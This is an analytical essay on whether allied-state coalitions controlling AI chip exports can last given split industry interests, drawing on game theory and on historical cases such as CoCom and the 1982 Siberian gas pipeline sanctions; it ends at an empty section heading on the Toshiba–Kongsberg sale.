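# Split industry interests in allied states and the durability of coalitions that control AI chips

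## Chip controls, the firms they touch and why allied states matter

The most capable AI systems run on specialised chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines. These restrictions are export controls, which require sellers to get government permission before shipping certain goods abroad. American firms supply only part of what a chip factory needs. A Dutch company builds the most important machine, Japanese companies build many of the others, a Taiwanese company makes most of the chips, and two South Korean companies make most of the memory used with them. If the United States bars its own firms from selling a product, a foreign competitor can often sell it instead, unless that competitor's government also forbids it.

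A compute governance coalition is a group of states that jointly limit or monitor access to advanced AI chips and the means of making them ("compute" means processing power). Its members disagree about how far to go, and so do the firms within each state. A company that sells etching machines to China, a memory maker with a factory there and a carmaker that depends on Chinese minerals may all answer to the same trade ministry but ask it for different things. How long a coalition lasts depends in good part on which firms the ministry listens to.

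### From tool to data centre

To make a chip, machines lay thin films on a disc of silicon, print circuit patterns on it with light, etch the patterns, and clean and inspect the result, repeating these steps to build up dozens of layers. Printing, or lithography, is the hardest part. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which the newest chips require. An older generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography, can still make some advanced chips. Japan's Tokyo Electron and several American companies lead in other kinds of tool, and Japanese firms are also strong in materials such as silicon wafers and speciality chemicals. Companies that supply these tools and materials are upstream firms. Downstream firms include the chipmakers that buy from them and the makers of servers, cars and electronics that use the chips.

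Nvidia, the American designer of the leading AI chips, owns no chip factories, so it pays a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, to fabricate them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) held a record 72.5 percent of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) put the runners-up, South Korea's Samsung and China's SMIC, at 5.9 percent and 5.4 percent. These figures count revenue from both old and new kinds of chip. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (2025), a survey by Allen and Goldston for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, puts TSMC's share of advanced chip production above 90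 percent.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside it and feed it data. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, had about 50 percent and 33 percent of HBM revenue, and the American firm Micron had 18 percent, according to estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%*. Samsung may since have taken the lead. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported that Bernstein analysts used Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix.

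Packaging joins processor and memory into one unit. TSMC does much of this work for AI chips itself, and ASE, also Taiwanese, is the largest specialist packaging company. Foxconn and other, smaller Taiwanese manufacturers then build the packaged chips into servers. Most of the servers go into the data centres of cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The leading cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are American.

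The United States is strongest in chip design and cloud services, while its allies hold most of the steps in between. As a consequence, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff" from Japan, Korea or Europe (quoted in Allen and Goldston).

### What a government can forbid

The basic tool of chip control is the export licence. Exporters must apply for permission to ship products on a government's control list, and officials approve or refuse. Two countries with identical lists can let through very different quantities of goods, depending on how officials decide. In March 2025 Allen and Goldston noted that American officials generally began from a presumption of denial when a company asked to sell controlled chips to China, which turned the licence requirement into a ban. Japan's 2023 controls on chipmaking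 tools did not include that presumption.

American law also allows controls based on something other than the product. End-user controls apply to particular customers. The best-known example is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence, including Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and the toolmaker Naura. End-use controls apply to particular purposes. Under the October 2022 rules, a supplier needed a licence even for otherwise uncontrolled items if a Chinese factory would use them to make logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, or memory above a set level of sophistication. Services controls apply to what people do, so Americans may not support advanced chip production in China without a licence, even when every machine involved is foreign. These controls matter a great deal in this industry because chipmaking tools constantly need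 repairs, spare parts, calibration and software updates.

The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or software, or on equipment that is itself a product of them. A machine that a Korean company builds in Korea and sells to China can therefore need a licence from Washington. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended the rule to foreign chipmaking tools containing any amount of US-origin circuitry, and it counted any chip made on American machines as US-origin. Allen and Goldston concluded that this covers effectively every chip in the world. The update also covered South Korean tools and high-bandwidth memory, on the grounds that South Korea had no equivalent controls, but South Korea could be exempted if it adopted them. Washington uses the rule both to close gaps in its controls and to press allies to adopt their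 own.

No ally has anything comparable, and Japan's export controls on South Korea show why that matters. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and related chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms moved production to subsidiaries inside South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. This was legal, and it largely defeated the purpose of the controls.

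The table lists the four governments' powers as Allen and Goldston found them in March 2025, plus one later change in Taiwan. WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction.

| | Lists of goods | End users | End uses | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EU list, plus national additions for public security or human rights | None; must rely on EU sanctions, which need unanimity | WMD, some military uses, cyber surveillance | WMD and some military uses |
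| Japan | International lists, plus national additions for international peace and security | List of organisations with WMD or certain military links | WMD and certain military uses | WMD |
| South Korea | International lists; since August 2024 also goods agreed with a smaller group of states | List drawn from UN sanctions | WMD and certain military uses | WMD |
| Taiwan | List modelled on the EU's, plus 12 categories of wafer-making equipment for China | Own entity list; Huawei and SMIC on it since June 2025 | WMD | None in export law |

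All four can add chips and chipmaking tools to their export control lists. But as of March 2025, none could match the American rules on exports used for advanced chip production or on services that support it, because their laws tie those powers mostly to weapons. Most also lack an easy way to single out China. Dutch and Japanese ministers have described their tool controls as neutral between countries.

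Legal limits alone do not explain why allied governments hold back. When the Netherlands and Japan agreed in 2023 to restrict more tools, they used powers they already had, in Japan's case under a 1949 statute. South Korea was more constrained because its Foreign Trade Act confined it to lists drawn up by the large international regimes. Its legislature loosened that wording in August 2024, but seven months later the government had still not used the new freedom on advanced chip technology. Allen and Goldston infer that enforcement capacity and willingness matter alongside legal authority.

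South Korea and Taiwan have been much more willing to act under other laws. South Korea requires approval for exports of 76 "national core technologies", and according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, it has often blocked transfers to China that would have hurt Korean competitiveness, even though the technology had no link to weapons. Taiwan has screened its chipmakers' investments in China since 2002. These laws keep know-how inside domestic companies, whereas export controls on tools and chips take customers away from them, and both governments have moved more slowly on those controls.

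### Coalitions in force and on paper

*Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023), written for the US Congress, gives two reasons for states to coordinate controls. A ban does little if the buyer can go to another supplier, and a country that restricts exports alone loses business to its competitors. Casey adds that no such arrangement has ever involved legally binding commitments. Some have had a standing institution and a closed membership, including CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western allies and Japan limited exports to the Communist bloc until 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is open to almost any state and works by consensus. Russia is a member, the founding text rules out targeting any one country, and adding an item can take three years. Washington has therefore bypassed it on chips and negotiated with a few governments at a time, each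 of which then writes its own rules. Today's coalition consists of these parallel rules, backed by American extraterritorial law.

Several writers on AI safety want to build a larger system on the same base. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international AI agency would set safeguards for training the most powerful AI systems and check that states apply them. Only states found compliant could import state-of-the-art AI chips in quantity. Belfield expects this threat to work because chips become outdated too quickly for any country to rely on a stockpile. The agreement would grow in stages, starting with a suppliers' registry that tracks each advanced chip from factory to data centre. Random audits would come next, followed by security features in the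 chips, such as location checks. Members would cut off states that stay outside only in the final stage.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sketches a "Compute Pause Button", a system that could halt AI training above a set scale. It would combine limits built into the hardware, chip tracking, export controls and caps on chip production.

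Both plans need the supplier states. Belfield sees an advantage in how few suppliers there are. Each sensitive item under nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three, located in five friendly places: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Only these five have to take an active part. Belfield expects them to do so because they share a fear of dangerous AI, because they will not want a "compute haven" undercutting their own regulation, and because of alliance politics. Al Ramiah and colleagues are more guarded and say they do not assume the political will exists.

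Belfield's argument is weakest in counting governments rather than companies. Five governments are few, but each must win the support of companies whose losses differ. The reward on offer, access to chips, works mainly on states that import them and gives toolmakers nothing. Much would also depend on how the controls are designed. A Secure Chips Agreement could reopen markets to suppliers, because any state that came into compliance, including China, could buy again. A production cap would reduce chipmakers' sales in every market at once, giving TSMC and SK Hynix far more reason to fight it than to fight the loss of some Chinese customers.

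Chip controls also assume that supply will stay concentrated for long enough. Belfield thought this concentration was unlikely to change in the foreseeable future. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the window is narrowing, and that the on-chip meters a treaty would most need will take 18 months to four years to develop and then about four more years to spread. The 2026 foundry figures give some support to both views, since TSMC's share has never been higher but SMIC's revenue rose 20 percent in a single quarter. If Ansari's timetable is right, a coalition would have to hold for most of a decade before the hardware that a treaty relies on was in place.

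### Who loses what

Export controls directly reduce toolmakers' sales. China took around half of Japan's exports of chipmaking tools in the first three quarters of 2024, so a strict control on sales there removes a large part of a company's income. A toolmaker's loss is worse when other countries do not impose the same control, because foreign suppliers can take the sales it gives up, which the trade calls backfilling. This is why a toolmaker may fight a control its own government proposes and then, once the control is in force, lobby just as hard for foreign rivals to face the same one. Over time, customers may also learn to do without the restricted supplier altogether. The US Defense Department concluded in 2007 that American controls on satellite technology had encouraged other countries, many of them allies, to build competing space industries, though Casey notes that some analysts dispute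 the finding.

Chip controls can both hurt and help chipmakers in allied states. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix put more than $20 billion into factories in the Chinese cities of Xi'an and Dalian around 2020 and 2021. Those factories need new tools and spare parts, and controls aimed at Chinese companies can cut them off as well, unless Washington grants an exemption such as validated end user status, a standing permission for a named foreign factory to receive controlled tools. China is also a large market. It took about 60 percent of South Korea's chip exports in 2022, worth some $66 billion, although that figure includes sales to foreign companies such as Apple that assemble their products there. But controls also restrict Chinese competitors. SMIC's share of the foundry market is half a percentage point below Samsung's, so Samsung benefits when SMIC cannot buy a machine. A Korean chipmaker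 could therefore reasonably want tight controls on tools for Chinese companies and none on tools for its own Chinese plants.

Retaliation falls on firms that merely use chips or that share a country with firms that make them. China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned in an interview that Beijing "won't just swallow this", and Beijing has since acquired the legal means to retaliate. A 2024 regulation created Chinese counterparts to the Entity List and, in Article 49, to the foreign direct product rule. In December of that year, China banned exports of certain critical minerals to the United States. Beijing does not have to target the company whose sales caused the dispute. It may prefer to spare that company if Chinese factories still need its machines, and instead hit a carmaker or an electronics firm that relies on Chinese inputs and had no part in the decision.

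### Why a few firms can weigh so much

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the classic account of why some of these interests get heard and others do not. When a benefit goes to everyone, each person can leave the work of securing it to somebody else, so large groups with small individual stakes tend to stay unorganised. A handful of companies with a great deal to lose does not have this problem. Export controls fit the pattern closely, because the populations of all the allied states share the gain in security while very few firms bear the cost. That cost is small for a national economy. Casey cites a review from 2000 in which estimates of the direct loss from American controls ran from 0.007 to 0.2 percent of GDP. While retaliation remains a threat, its cost is also spread thinly, over many possible victims who have little reason to organise. Once a missing part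 stops a production line, it is clear who bears the cost, and a lobby may appear within days.

Robert Putnam's article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) connects such pressure to negotiations between governments. A negotiator sits at two tables, one with foreign counterparts and one with the people at home who must accept the result. Putnam calls the set of deals that could pass at home the "win-set", and two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. A small win-set makes failure more likely, but a minister who can credibly say that parliament and industry will accept no more may get better terms. Putnam also distinguishes deliberate cheating from involuntary defection, in which a government intends to keep its word but cannot get the support it needs at home. For chip controls, the two problems need different remedies. Threats may deter a government that is tempted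 to cheat, while one that lacks domestic support needs a concession to offer at home, such as an exemption for a factory or money for a firm that has lost its market. The foreign direct product rule lets Washington bypass domestic politics in allied states, because it binds a Dutch or Korean company whatever that company's government has agreed, but using it can easily shrink the win-set for the next negotiation.

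Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) found that a state leading sanctions got more help from other states when it visibly bore heavy costs itself, which made its commitment believable, and when it worked through an international institution, which tied the issue to other things its partners valued. The United States met the first condition in October 2022, when it restricted American toolmakers before any ally had committed to do the same. Casey describes unilateral controls as a known way to show hesitant suppliers that the first mover is serious. The chip coalition looks weak on the second condition because it has no institution of its own.

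### An illustrative example

To illustrate how these pressures combine, suppose two supplier states each choose whether to restrict sales to China. The payoffs are invented and combine income and security. If both restrict sales, each gets 130. If both sell, each gets 100. If only one sells, it gets 160 and the other gets 0, having lost its sales without keeping the goods out of China.

Whatever the other state does, each state does better by selling. It gets 160 instead of 130 if the other holds back, and 100 instead of 0 if the other sells. So both sell, and each ends up 30 worse off than if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the temptation is to backfill.

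The payoffs change if an outside power penalizes any state that sells, for instance by restricting its access to American technology. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress meant to make allies align their controls, attempts to create such pressure. The payoffs change again if China then punishes any state that restrains sales. The table gives one state's payoff in each situation. An outcome is stable if neither state can gain by changing its choice alone.

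| Penalty for selling | Retaliation for restraint | Both restrain | Sells alone | Both sell | Restrains alone | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 130 | 160 | 100 | 0 | Both sell |
| 40 | 0 | 130 | 120 | 60 | 0 | Both restrain, or both sell |
| 40 | 20 | 110 | 120 | 60 | −20 | Both sell |
| 60 | 20 | 110 | 100 | 40 | −20 | Both restrain, or both sell |

A penalty of 40 is at first enough to sustain joint restraint, because a state that breaks ranks gets 120 instead of 130. Joint selling is also stable, because a state that stopped selling on its own would drop from 60 to 0. Retaliation of 20 then lowers the payoff from joint restraint to 110, so a state does better by breaking ranks and getting 120. Raising the penalty to 60 makes joint restraint stable again.

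In general, joint restraint is stable when the American penalty for breaking ranks exceeds Chinese retaliation by at least 30, the original gain from breaking ranks. Any increase in Chinese retaliation therefore calls for an equal increase in the American penalty, or a payment of the same size to the states that restrain.

The stability of joint restraint does not ensure that states will reach it. In the second and fourth rows, a state does better by restraining sales only if it thinks the other is more than six in seven (about 86 percent) likely to do the same. Below that, selling is the safer choice even for a government that would prefer joint restraint. Restraint would be the better choice regardless of what the other state does only if the penalty exceeded the retaliation by more than 100. It would be easier to raise each state's confidence in the other, with rules that start on the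 same day, shared licensing data and some way to see what the other side ships.

The example covers a single round, but states that deal with each other year after year can also punish a defector later. It also treats each state as one player that pools its gains and losses. In practice, the extra income a state gains by selling alone goes to a toolmaker, while the 20 lost to retaliation may fall on a car factory in another province, and the toolmaker doesn't have to compensate the factory.

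## CoCom and the Siberian gas pipeline dispute

CoCom, the Paris-based Cold War committee on export controls, grew out of talks between the United States, Britain and France, and other governments joined with varying enthusiasm. The members agreed on its framework in November 1949, probably without writing it down. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, suggests that secrecy kept some governments in, because domestic opposition or conflicts with their own laws might have forced them out of a public arrangement.

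CoCom began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined that year, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s, bringing the total to 17 according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), which compares CoCom with today's chip controls. South Korea and Taiwan were never members.

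American aid held CoCom together at first. In 1949, US aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. By 1955, aid had fallen to $2 billion and the trade had grown to nearly $2.5 billion. In the Battle Act, the United States threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to Communist states, but it never did. CoCom outlived this leverage because its members still found it useful. The Office of Technology Assessment found that West German, French and Japanese officials accepted the need to withhold military technology. They disagreed with Washington about civilian goods that an army could also use.

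### How the committee worked

CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear goods and industrial goods. Members argued mainly about the industrial list, because it covered products with many civilian customers, such as computers, jet engines and machine tools. They agreed not to sell some of these goods without permission and to limit the quantities of others. They could sell a third group freely if they kept track of the buyer and reported the sale.

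A company that wanted to sell an embargoed product applied to its own government. If the government supported the sale, it sent the request to CoCom in Paris, where delegates met every week and were supposed to decide within 18 days. One objection could stop a sale, because decisions had to be unanimous. But CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish anyone. Each government applied the decisions through its own law and policed its own firms, and a government that failed to win approval could claim a national interest and let the sale go ahead. By one American official's count, this happened about 12 times in 30 years. More often, governments kept awkward cases away from the committee and settled them privately.

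The Office of Technology Assessment counted 1,380 requests for exceptions in 1974, 1,798 in 1975 and just under 1,100 in each of the next two years. Lind and Mastanduno's statement that exceptions rose into the thousands a year during the détente of the 1970s is therefore a little high. Members approved most requests, refusing 12 in 1974 and 31 in 1977. The United States objected to 30 of those 31. The value of approved sales rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977.

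The United States was the strictest member, yet it filed about four in ten of the requests, largely because American firms led the world in computers. It also took the longest to answer other members' requests, and some Europeans suspected that the delays were meant to help American companies. The Americans had complaints too. In July 1978 President Carter refused the American firm Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision nine months later, but a French firm got the contract.

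Commercial rivalry also helped enforce the rules. German and French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that companies watched their foreign competitors for forbidden sales, purely out of self-interest. A common list therefore gave some exporters who disliked the controls a reason to police them.

### Britain breaks ranks over China

During the Korean War, CoCom's members set up a sister committee, ChinCom, which for a time applied tighter limits to China than CoCom applied to the Soviet Union. This gap, known as the "China differential", grew in 1954 when CoCom shortened its list of restricted exports to the Soviet Union (Kalijarvi 1957, *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*).

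British ministers wanted to end the China differential, which restricted exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet bloc. In January 1957 Selwyn Lloyd, the foreign secretary, told Parliament that Britain had to consult its allies, "not all of whom share our views", before relaxing the controls. He added that the exceptions procedure gave Britain "some latitude", according to Hansard (1957), the official record of debates. Washington considered accepting looser rules for China if its allies tightened those for the Soviet bloc. Caccia questioned this trade in *Letter From the British Ambassador*.

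Three weeks of talks in May did not settle the matter. On 30 May Lloyd announced that Britain would use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc, and would immediately license sales to China of goods that it already allowed Soviet buyers to have. According to Hansard, he told MPs that the other members seemed to have been waiting for Britain and that he expected most of them to follow. The differential disappeared that year, and ChinCom stopped working as a separate body.

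Britain stayed in CoCom and kept its embargo on everything that both lists covered. But the episode shows a weakness in the unanimity rule. One member could block the removal of a restriction but couldn't make another member observe it. Once a large exporter stopped observing it, the others would lose sales if they continued to. The restriction may have had little effect by then. The CIA estimated China's gain from ending the differential at about $35 million in prices and transport, which suggests that China was already getting many of the goods by more expensive routes.

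### A rehearsal with steel pipe

Five years later the United States tried to stop its allies from selling the Soviet Union wide steel pipe for an oil pipeline. It took the proposal to NATO because it knew Britain would not agree in CoCom. West Germany complied and made three steel companies cancel contracts worth $28 million. The governing coalition avoided losing a vote on the matter by walking out of parliament, which left it without a quorum. Britain, Italy and Japan went on selling pipe.

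The embargo delayed the pipeline by about a year and pushed the Soviet Union into making its own pipe. By 1965 Soviet mills were producing 600,000 tons a year of a size they had not made in 1961. German industry remembered the sales it had lost, and in 1982 the historian Angela Stent predicted that the Germans would not again give up business while their competitors went ahead. The Congressional Research Service reprinted her article for members of Congress in *Soviet Pipeline* (1982).

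### The gas contracts and the machines

By then the dispute was over a Soviet plan for a gas pipeline of some 4,650 kilometres from the Urengoy field in Siberia to the country's western border, where it would connect to the European network. *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982), another briefing for Congress, describes the terms. The German utility Ruhrgas signed its contract on 20 November 1981. West Germany would take 10.5 billion cubic metres a year for 25 years and France 8 billion. Austria agreed to 1.5 billion, while Italy paused to reconsider. The contracts set a minimum price and tied anything above it to the price of oil. German and French banks lent money for the equipment, and the French government guaranteed the French loans.

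Gas loses pressure as it travels, so the pipeline needed 41 compressor stations to keep it moving. Turbines that burned some of the gas would drive the compressors. The American company General Electric (GE) had designed the rotor, the spinning core of each turbine. Three European firms planned to buy rotors from GE and build turbines around them: John Brown in Britain, AEG-Kanis in West Germany and Nuovo Pignone in Italy. Alsthom-Atlantique in France had bought the technology in 1980 and was the only West European firm that could make the rotors itself.

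Most of the European figures in the table come from the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline*, a secret assessment from August 1982. Pipelayers are heavy tractors that lower pipe into the ground.

| Company | Business at issue | What it stood to lose or gain |
|---|---|---|
| John Brown (Britain) | 21 turbines | Loss of about $250 million and 1,700 jobs |
| AEG-Kanis (West Germany) | 42 turbines, about $250 million | Nearly two years' sales, at a firm with 2,900 employees |
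| Nuovo Pignone (Italy) | 19 compressor stations with 57 turbines, $560 million | Up to a year and a half's sales |
| Alsthom-Atlantique (France) | 40 sets of rotors, $60 million | Less than 3 percent of a year's sales |
| Dresser France (American-owned) | 21 compressors | Access to American goods and technology |
| General Electric (US) | Rotors worth $175 million | The whole order |
| Caterpillar (US) | 200 pipelayers | The order, and its place in the Soviet market |
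| Komatsu (Japan) | 900 pipelayers | Gained most of the market share Caterpillar lost |

Losing the orders threatened the survival of some of these firms. AEG-Kanis belonged to AEG-Telefunken, which had 96,000 workers and was close to bankruptcy, though the CIA thought AEG-Telefunken could not survive in its existing form even with the pipeline. John Brown's parent company was worth only slightly more than it might lose on the turbine contract.

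### Sanctions and defiance

Poland's Communist government declared martial law on 13 December 1981. President Reagan held the Soviet Union partly responsible, and on 30 December he banned American companies from selling it equipment for refining or moving oil and gas. The ban stopped Caterpillar from delivering its pipelayers and GE from sending its rotors, apart from 20 sets already in Europe. It was an American foreign policy measure, unconnected to the lists that CoCom members agreed in Paris.

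"If you can't buy from Caterpillar, you simply buy from Komatsu," a Caterpillar spokesman told Multinational Monitor (1982). Multinational Monitor (1987) later reported that Komatsu had picked up most of the business. It also described a fear among American exporters, which would outlast the sanctions, that foreign customers would stop relying on suppliers whose government might cancel a signed contract.

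GE's rotors were harder to replace, but the December ban left Alsthom free to make them. Around the Versailles summit in early June 1982, American officials indicated that the United States would take no further action against the pipeline if European governments agreed to restrict subsidised loans to Moscow. On 18 June Reagan extended the ban anyway, to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that made equipment under American licences. Officials who favoured economic pressure on Moscow, mostly in the Pentagon and the White House, had prevailed over colleagues at the State Department and the Treasury who thought the sanctions would mainly alienate allies.

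The legal basis was a clause the United States had long required in technology licences, which obliged foreign buyers to follow American rules when they resold the technology or products made with it. Alsthom argued that its licence only stopped it from selling GE's technology, and that it could sell the rotors to anyone. European governments objected that Washington was claiming authority over companies on their soil and rewriting those companies' existing contracts. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, usually a close ally of Reagan's, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." Washington has since returned to this kind of extraterritorial control with the foreign direct product rule.

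France ordered its companies to deliver. On 2 August Britain announced that it would do the same, including for three subsidiaries of American companies, under a law that let it block foreign trade rules. Italy's foreign ministry declared that firms would honour their contracts, then assured American diplomats that it had not yet told Nuovo Pignone to disobey. The West German government wanted AEG-Kanis to deliver but believed it had no power to compel it. In late August, *Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S.* (1982), a newspaper article, described Britain, West Germany and Italy as all ordering their firms to proceed, though West Germany may have been encouraging its firms rather than ordering them.

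The *Borodine* left Le Havre for Riga with three compressors made by Dresser France. The United States immediately stopped exports of American goods and technology to Dresser France and to Creusot-Loire, one of the main contractors. The Christian Science Monitor's *British ignore US policy, send turbines to USSR* (1982) reported that a Soviet freighter left Glasgow on 9 September with six of John Brown's turbines. Washington chose a milder penalty for John Brown because a full ban could have destroyed the company. By October, French, British, Italian and German firms had defied the sanctions, and a bill in Congress to overturn them had failed despite protests from American business.

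Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982, according to the New York Times coverage cited in *Reagan Pipeline Sanctions* (2017). He said the allies had agreed to work out a tougher common policy on trade with the Soviet bloc. France immediately denied being part of any such agreement.

The pressure had little effect on gas deliveries. In August the CIA expected the new pipeline to open about a year late, but the Soviet Union could begin deliveries on time through existing pipelines, which had at least 6 billion cubic metres a year of spare capacity. Missing turbines also had a limited effect, because the flow of gas falls proportionally less than compressor power. The CIA calculated that a pipeline short of some of its compressors could still carry about 25 billion cubic metres a year, more than West European customers had ordered.

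### Why machine builders and gas buyers agreed

The equipment makers and the gas utilities wanted different things from the pipeline. John Brown and AEG-Kanis needed orders in the middle of a recession. The CIA estimated that perhaps several tens of thousands of jobs were at stake across the four countries. This was a small number nationally, but many of the jobs were in regions that already had high unemployment. Ruhrgas and Gaz de France wanted a cheap alternative to Middle Eastern oil. Western Europe imported more than half its energy, mostly from OPEC countries, while the new gas would meet only about 3 percent of its energy needs. European governments therefore thought the pipeline would make their supplies safer, while the US government saw it as a new form of dependence.

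Both groups nevertheless needed the same pipeline. The utilities could not get the full volume of gas until the compressors were running, and the Soviet Union needed gas revenue to repay the loans that had financed the compressors. The businesses likely to gain from cancelling the pipeline were mostly in other countries. One American proposal, for instance, was to replace Soviet gas with American coal. A minister in Paris or Bonn could therefore defend machine builders, utilities and banks with one decision. Business interests in chip controls are rarely this closely aligned.

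The interests of turbine makers and gas utilities might have diverged had the dispute lasted, because a maker could face heavy penalties for late delivery while a utility could wait for its gas. Time's *East-West* later reported that demand had dropped, that oil had fallen from $34 to $29 a barrel and that European buyers were trying to renegotiate. One French economist thought France would not need the Soviet gas at all.

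The equipment makers were less united than their governments. According to the CIA, most of them would probably have obeyed the sanctions if left to decide for themselves. Alsthom did not want to damage a 20-year relationship with GE over a small order. John Brown was in the worst position. Breaking the Soviet contract could bankrupt it, but so could an American blacklisting, because all its turbines used GE parts. It hoped the United States would let it ship the six turbines it had ready. Its second choice was for the British government to order it to ship them, because it might then be able to claim damages from that government.

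Business interests only partly explain why European governments defied American pressure. The firms gave governments a reason to protect the pipeline contracts, but the governments cared at least as much about who made the rules in their own countries. They also thought trade made the Soviet Union easier to live with. American pressure worked reasonably well on companies, which feared losing their supplier. It failed when it turned a commercial problem for a few companies into a question of sovereignty, on which no European government could easily give way.

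The dispute changed how Europe handled gas. In an oral history for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, the American diplomat Ries recalled that gas companies had previously run European gas policy more or less by themselves. Afterwards, governments began to weigh the political risks of depending on one supplier.

### The end of CoCom

CoCom survived the pipeline dispute and in some ways grew stronger. The National Academies' *Assessing Multilateral Export Controls* describes a series of high-level meetings in the 1980s. At one in 1983, members discussed the shortage of staff, space and equipment at CoCom's Paris office. In 1985 they introduced continuous reviews of the list of controlled goods and faster decisions on sales to China, which they had once treated more strictly than the Soviet Union.

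CoCom ended because its members no longer faced a common enemy. When a delegation from the National Academies toured Western Europe around 1990, almost nobody it met wanted to abolish export controls altogether, but Europeans asked for a much shorter list of controlled items. They no longer took the prospect of a Soviet invasion seriously, and many, especially in Germany, saw the East as a promising market. The members disbanded CoCom in 1994, and the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later.

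### Did it work?

Lind and Mastanduno think CoCom's record is a reason to doubt that chip controls will achieve much. They argue that initially narrow controls kept expanding, which made them harder to enforce and gave allies more reason to defect. Soviet buyers obtained the technology anyway, and the effort to stop them divided the allies, even though the Soviet threat was close by and trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded about a tenth of members' total trade.

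The evidence on expansion is mixed. CoCom's embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, but fell to 118 by July 1958 and stood at 149 in 1976. Item counts are a crude measure, since one entry can cover a single machine or a whole technology, but they suggest that the list grew in a crisis and shrank afterwards rather than only growing. Lind and Mastanduno's account of Washington's ambitions is better supported. In the late 1970s American officials tried to extend controls from products to manufacturing know-how, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan they pressed for limits on ordinary personal computers.

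The leaks were large. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) reports that the Soviet Union obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment from the early 1970s to the early 1980s. More than 300 firms in over 30 countries helped divert goods. Some exporters knowingly broke the rules, most notoriously Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg, which sold the Soviet Union milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers.

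Yet smuggling on this scale also shows that the controls made Western technology harder to get. In the late 1970s the Soviet government set aside about half a billion roubles a year just for single examples of Western hardware and documents, which it would hardly have done if it could have bought everything openly. The economist Philip Hanson, whose 1981 study Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, concluded that the embargo "probably" constrained Soviet military development by delaying it. Maurice Mountain, who had run export controls at the Pentagon, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years.

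The best-known figures come from the Pentagon's 1985 paper, which reported that the West's lead in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later, mainly because of equipment the Soviet Union had acquired. At the midpoints of these ranges, the lead fell from 11 years to five, so Soviet industry would have had to cover about 16 years of Western progress in ten.

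These numbers cannot all measure the same thing. Mountain's two to five years is far below the Pentagon's figure for roughly the same period. CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), published six months before the Pentagon's paper, gave figures that varied by product, from at least three years for internal memory to more than ten for high-performance magnetic storage. The Pentagon also had reason to stress the losses because it was arguing for better protection of Western technology.

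The estimates support the view that the Soviet Union was behind and that Western equipment helped it catch up. They are much weaker evidence of CoCom's effect, because none of them establishes how large the gap would have been without CoCom. Soviet industry had deep problems of its own, which could make even a leaky embargo appear to work well. Factory managers worked to quotas and had little reward for trying anything new. Copying took so long that a finished copy was already out of date. Hanson found that one group of Soviet plant managers had made a British supplier rewrite "open valve A" as "open valve A using both hands, three times counterclockwise".

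Lind and Mastanduno therefore doubt that the results would carry over to China, whose companies are much better at absorbing foreign technology. They advise against a new CoCom, which would force states such as South Korea to choose a side publicly. By contrast, the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* credits a strong multilateral approach with making the Cold War controls manageable, and argues that China's place in the world economy makes a new CoCom with effective enforcement more necessary.

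## The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale and its aftermath

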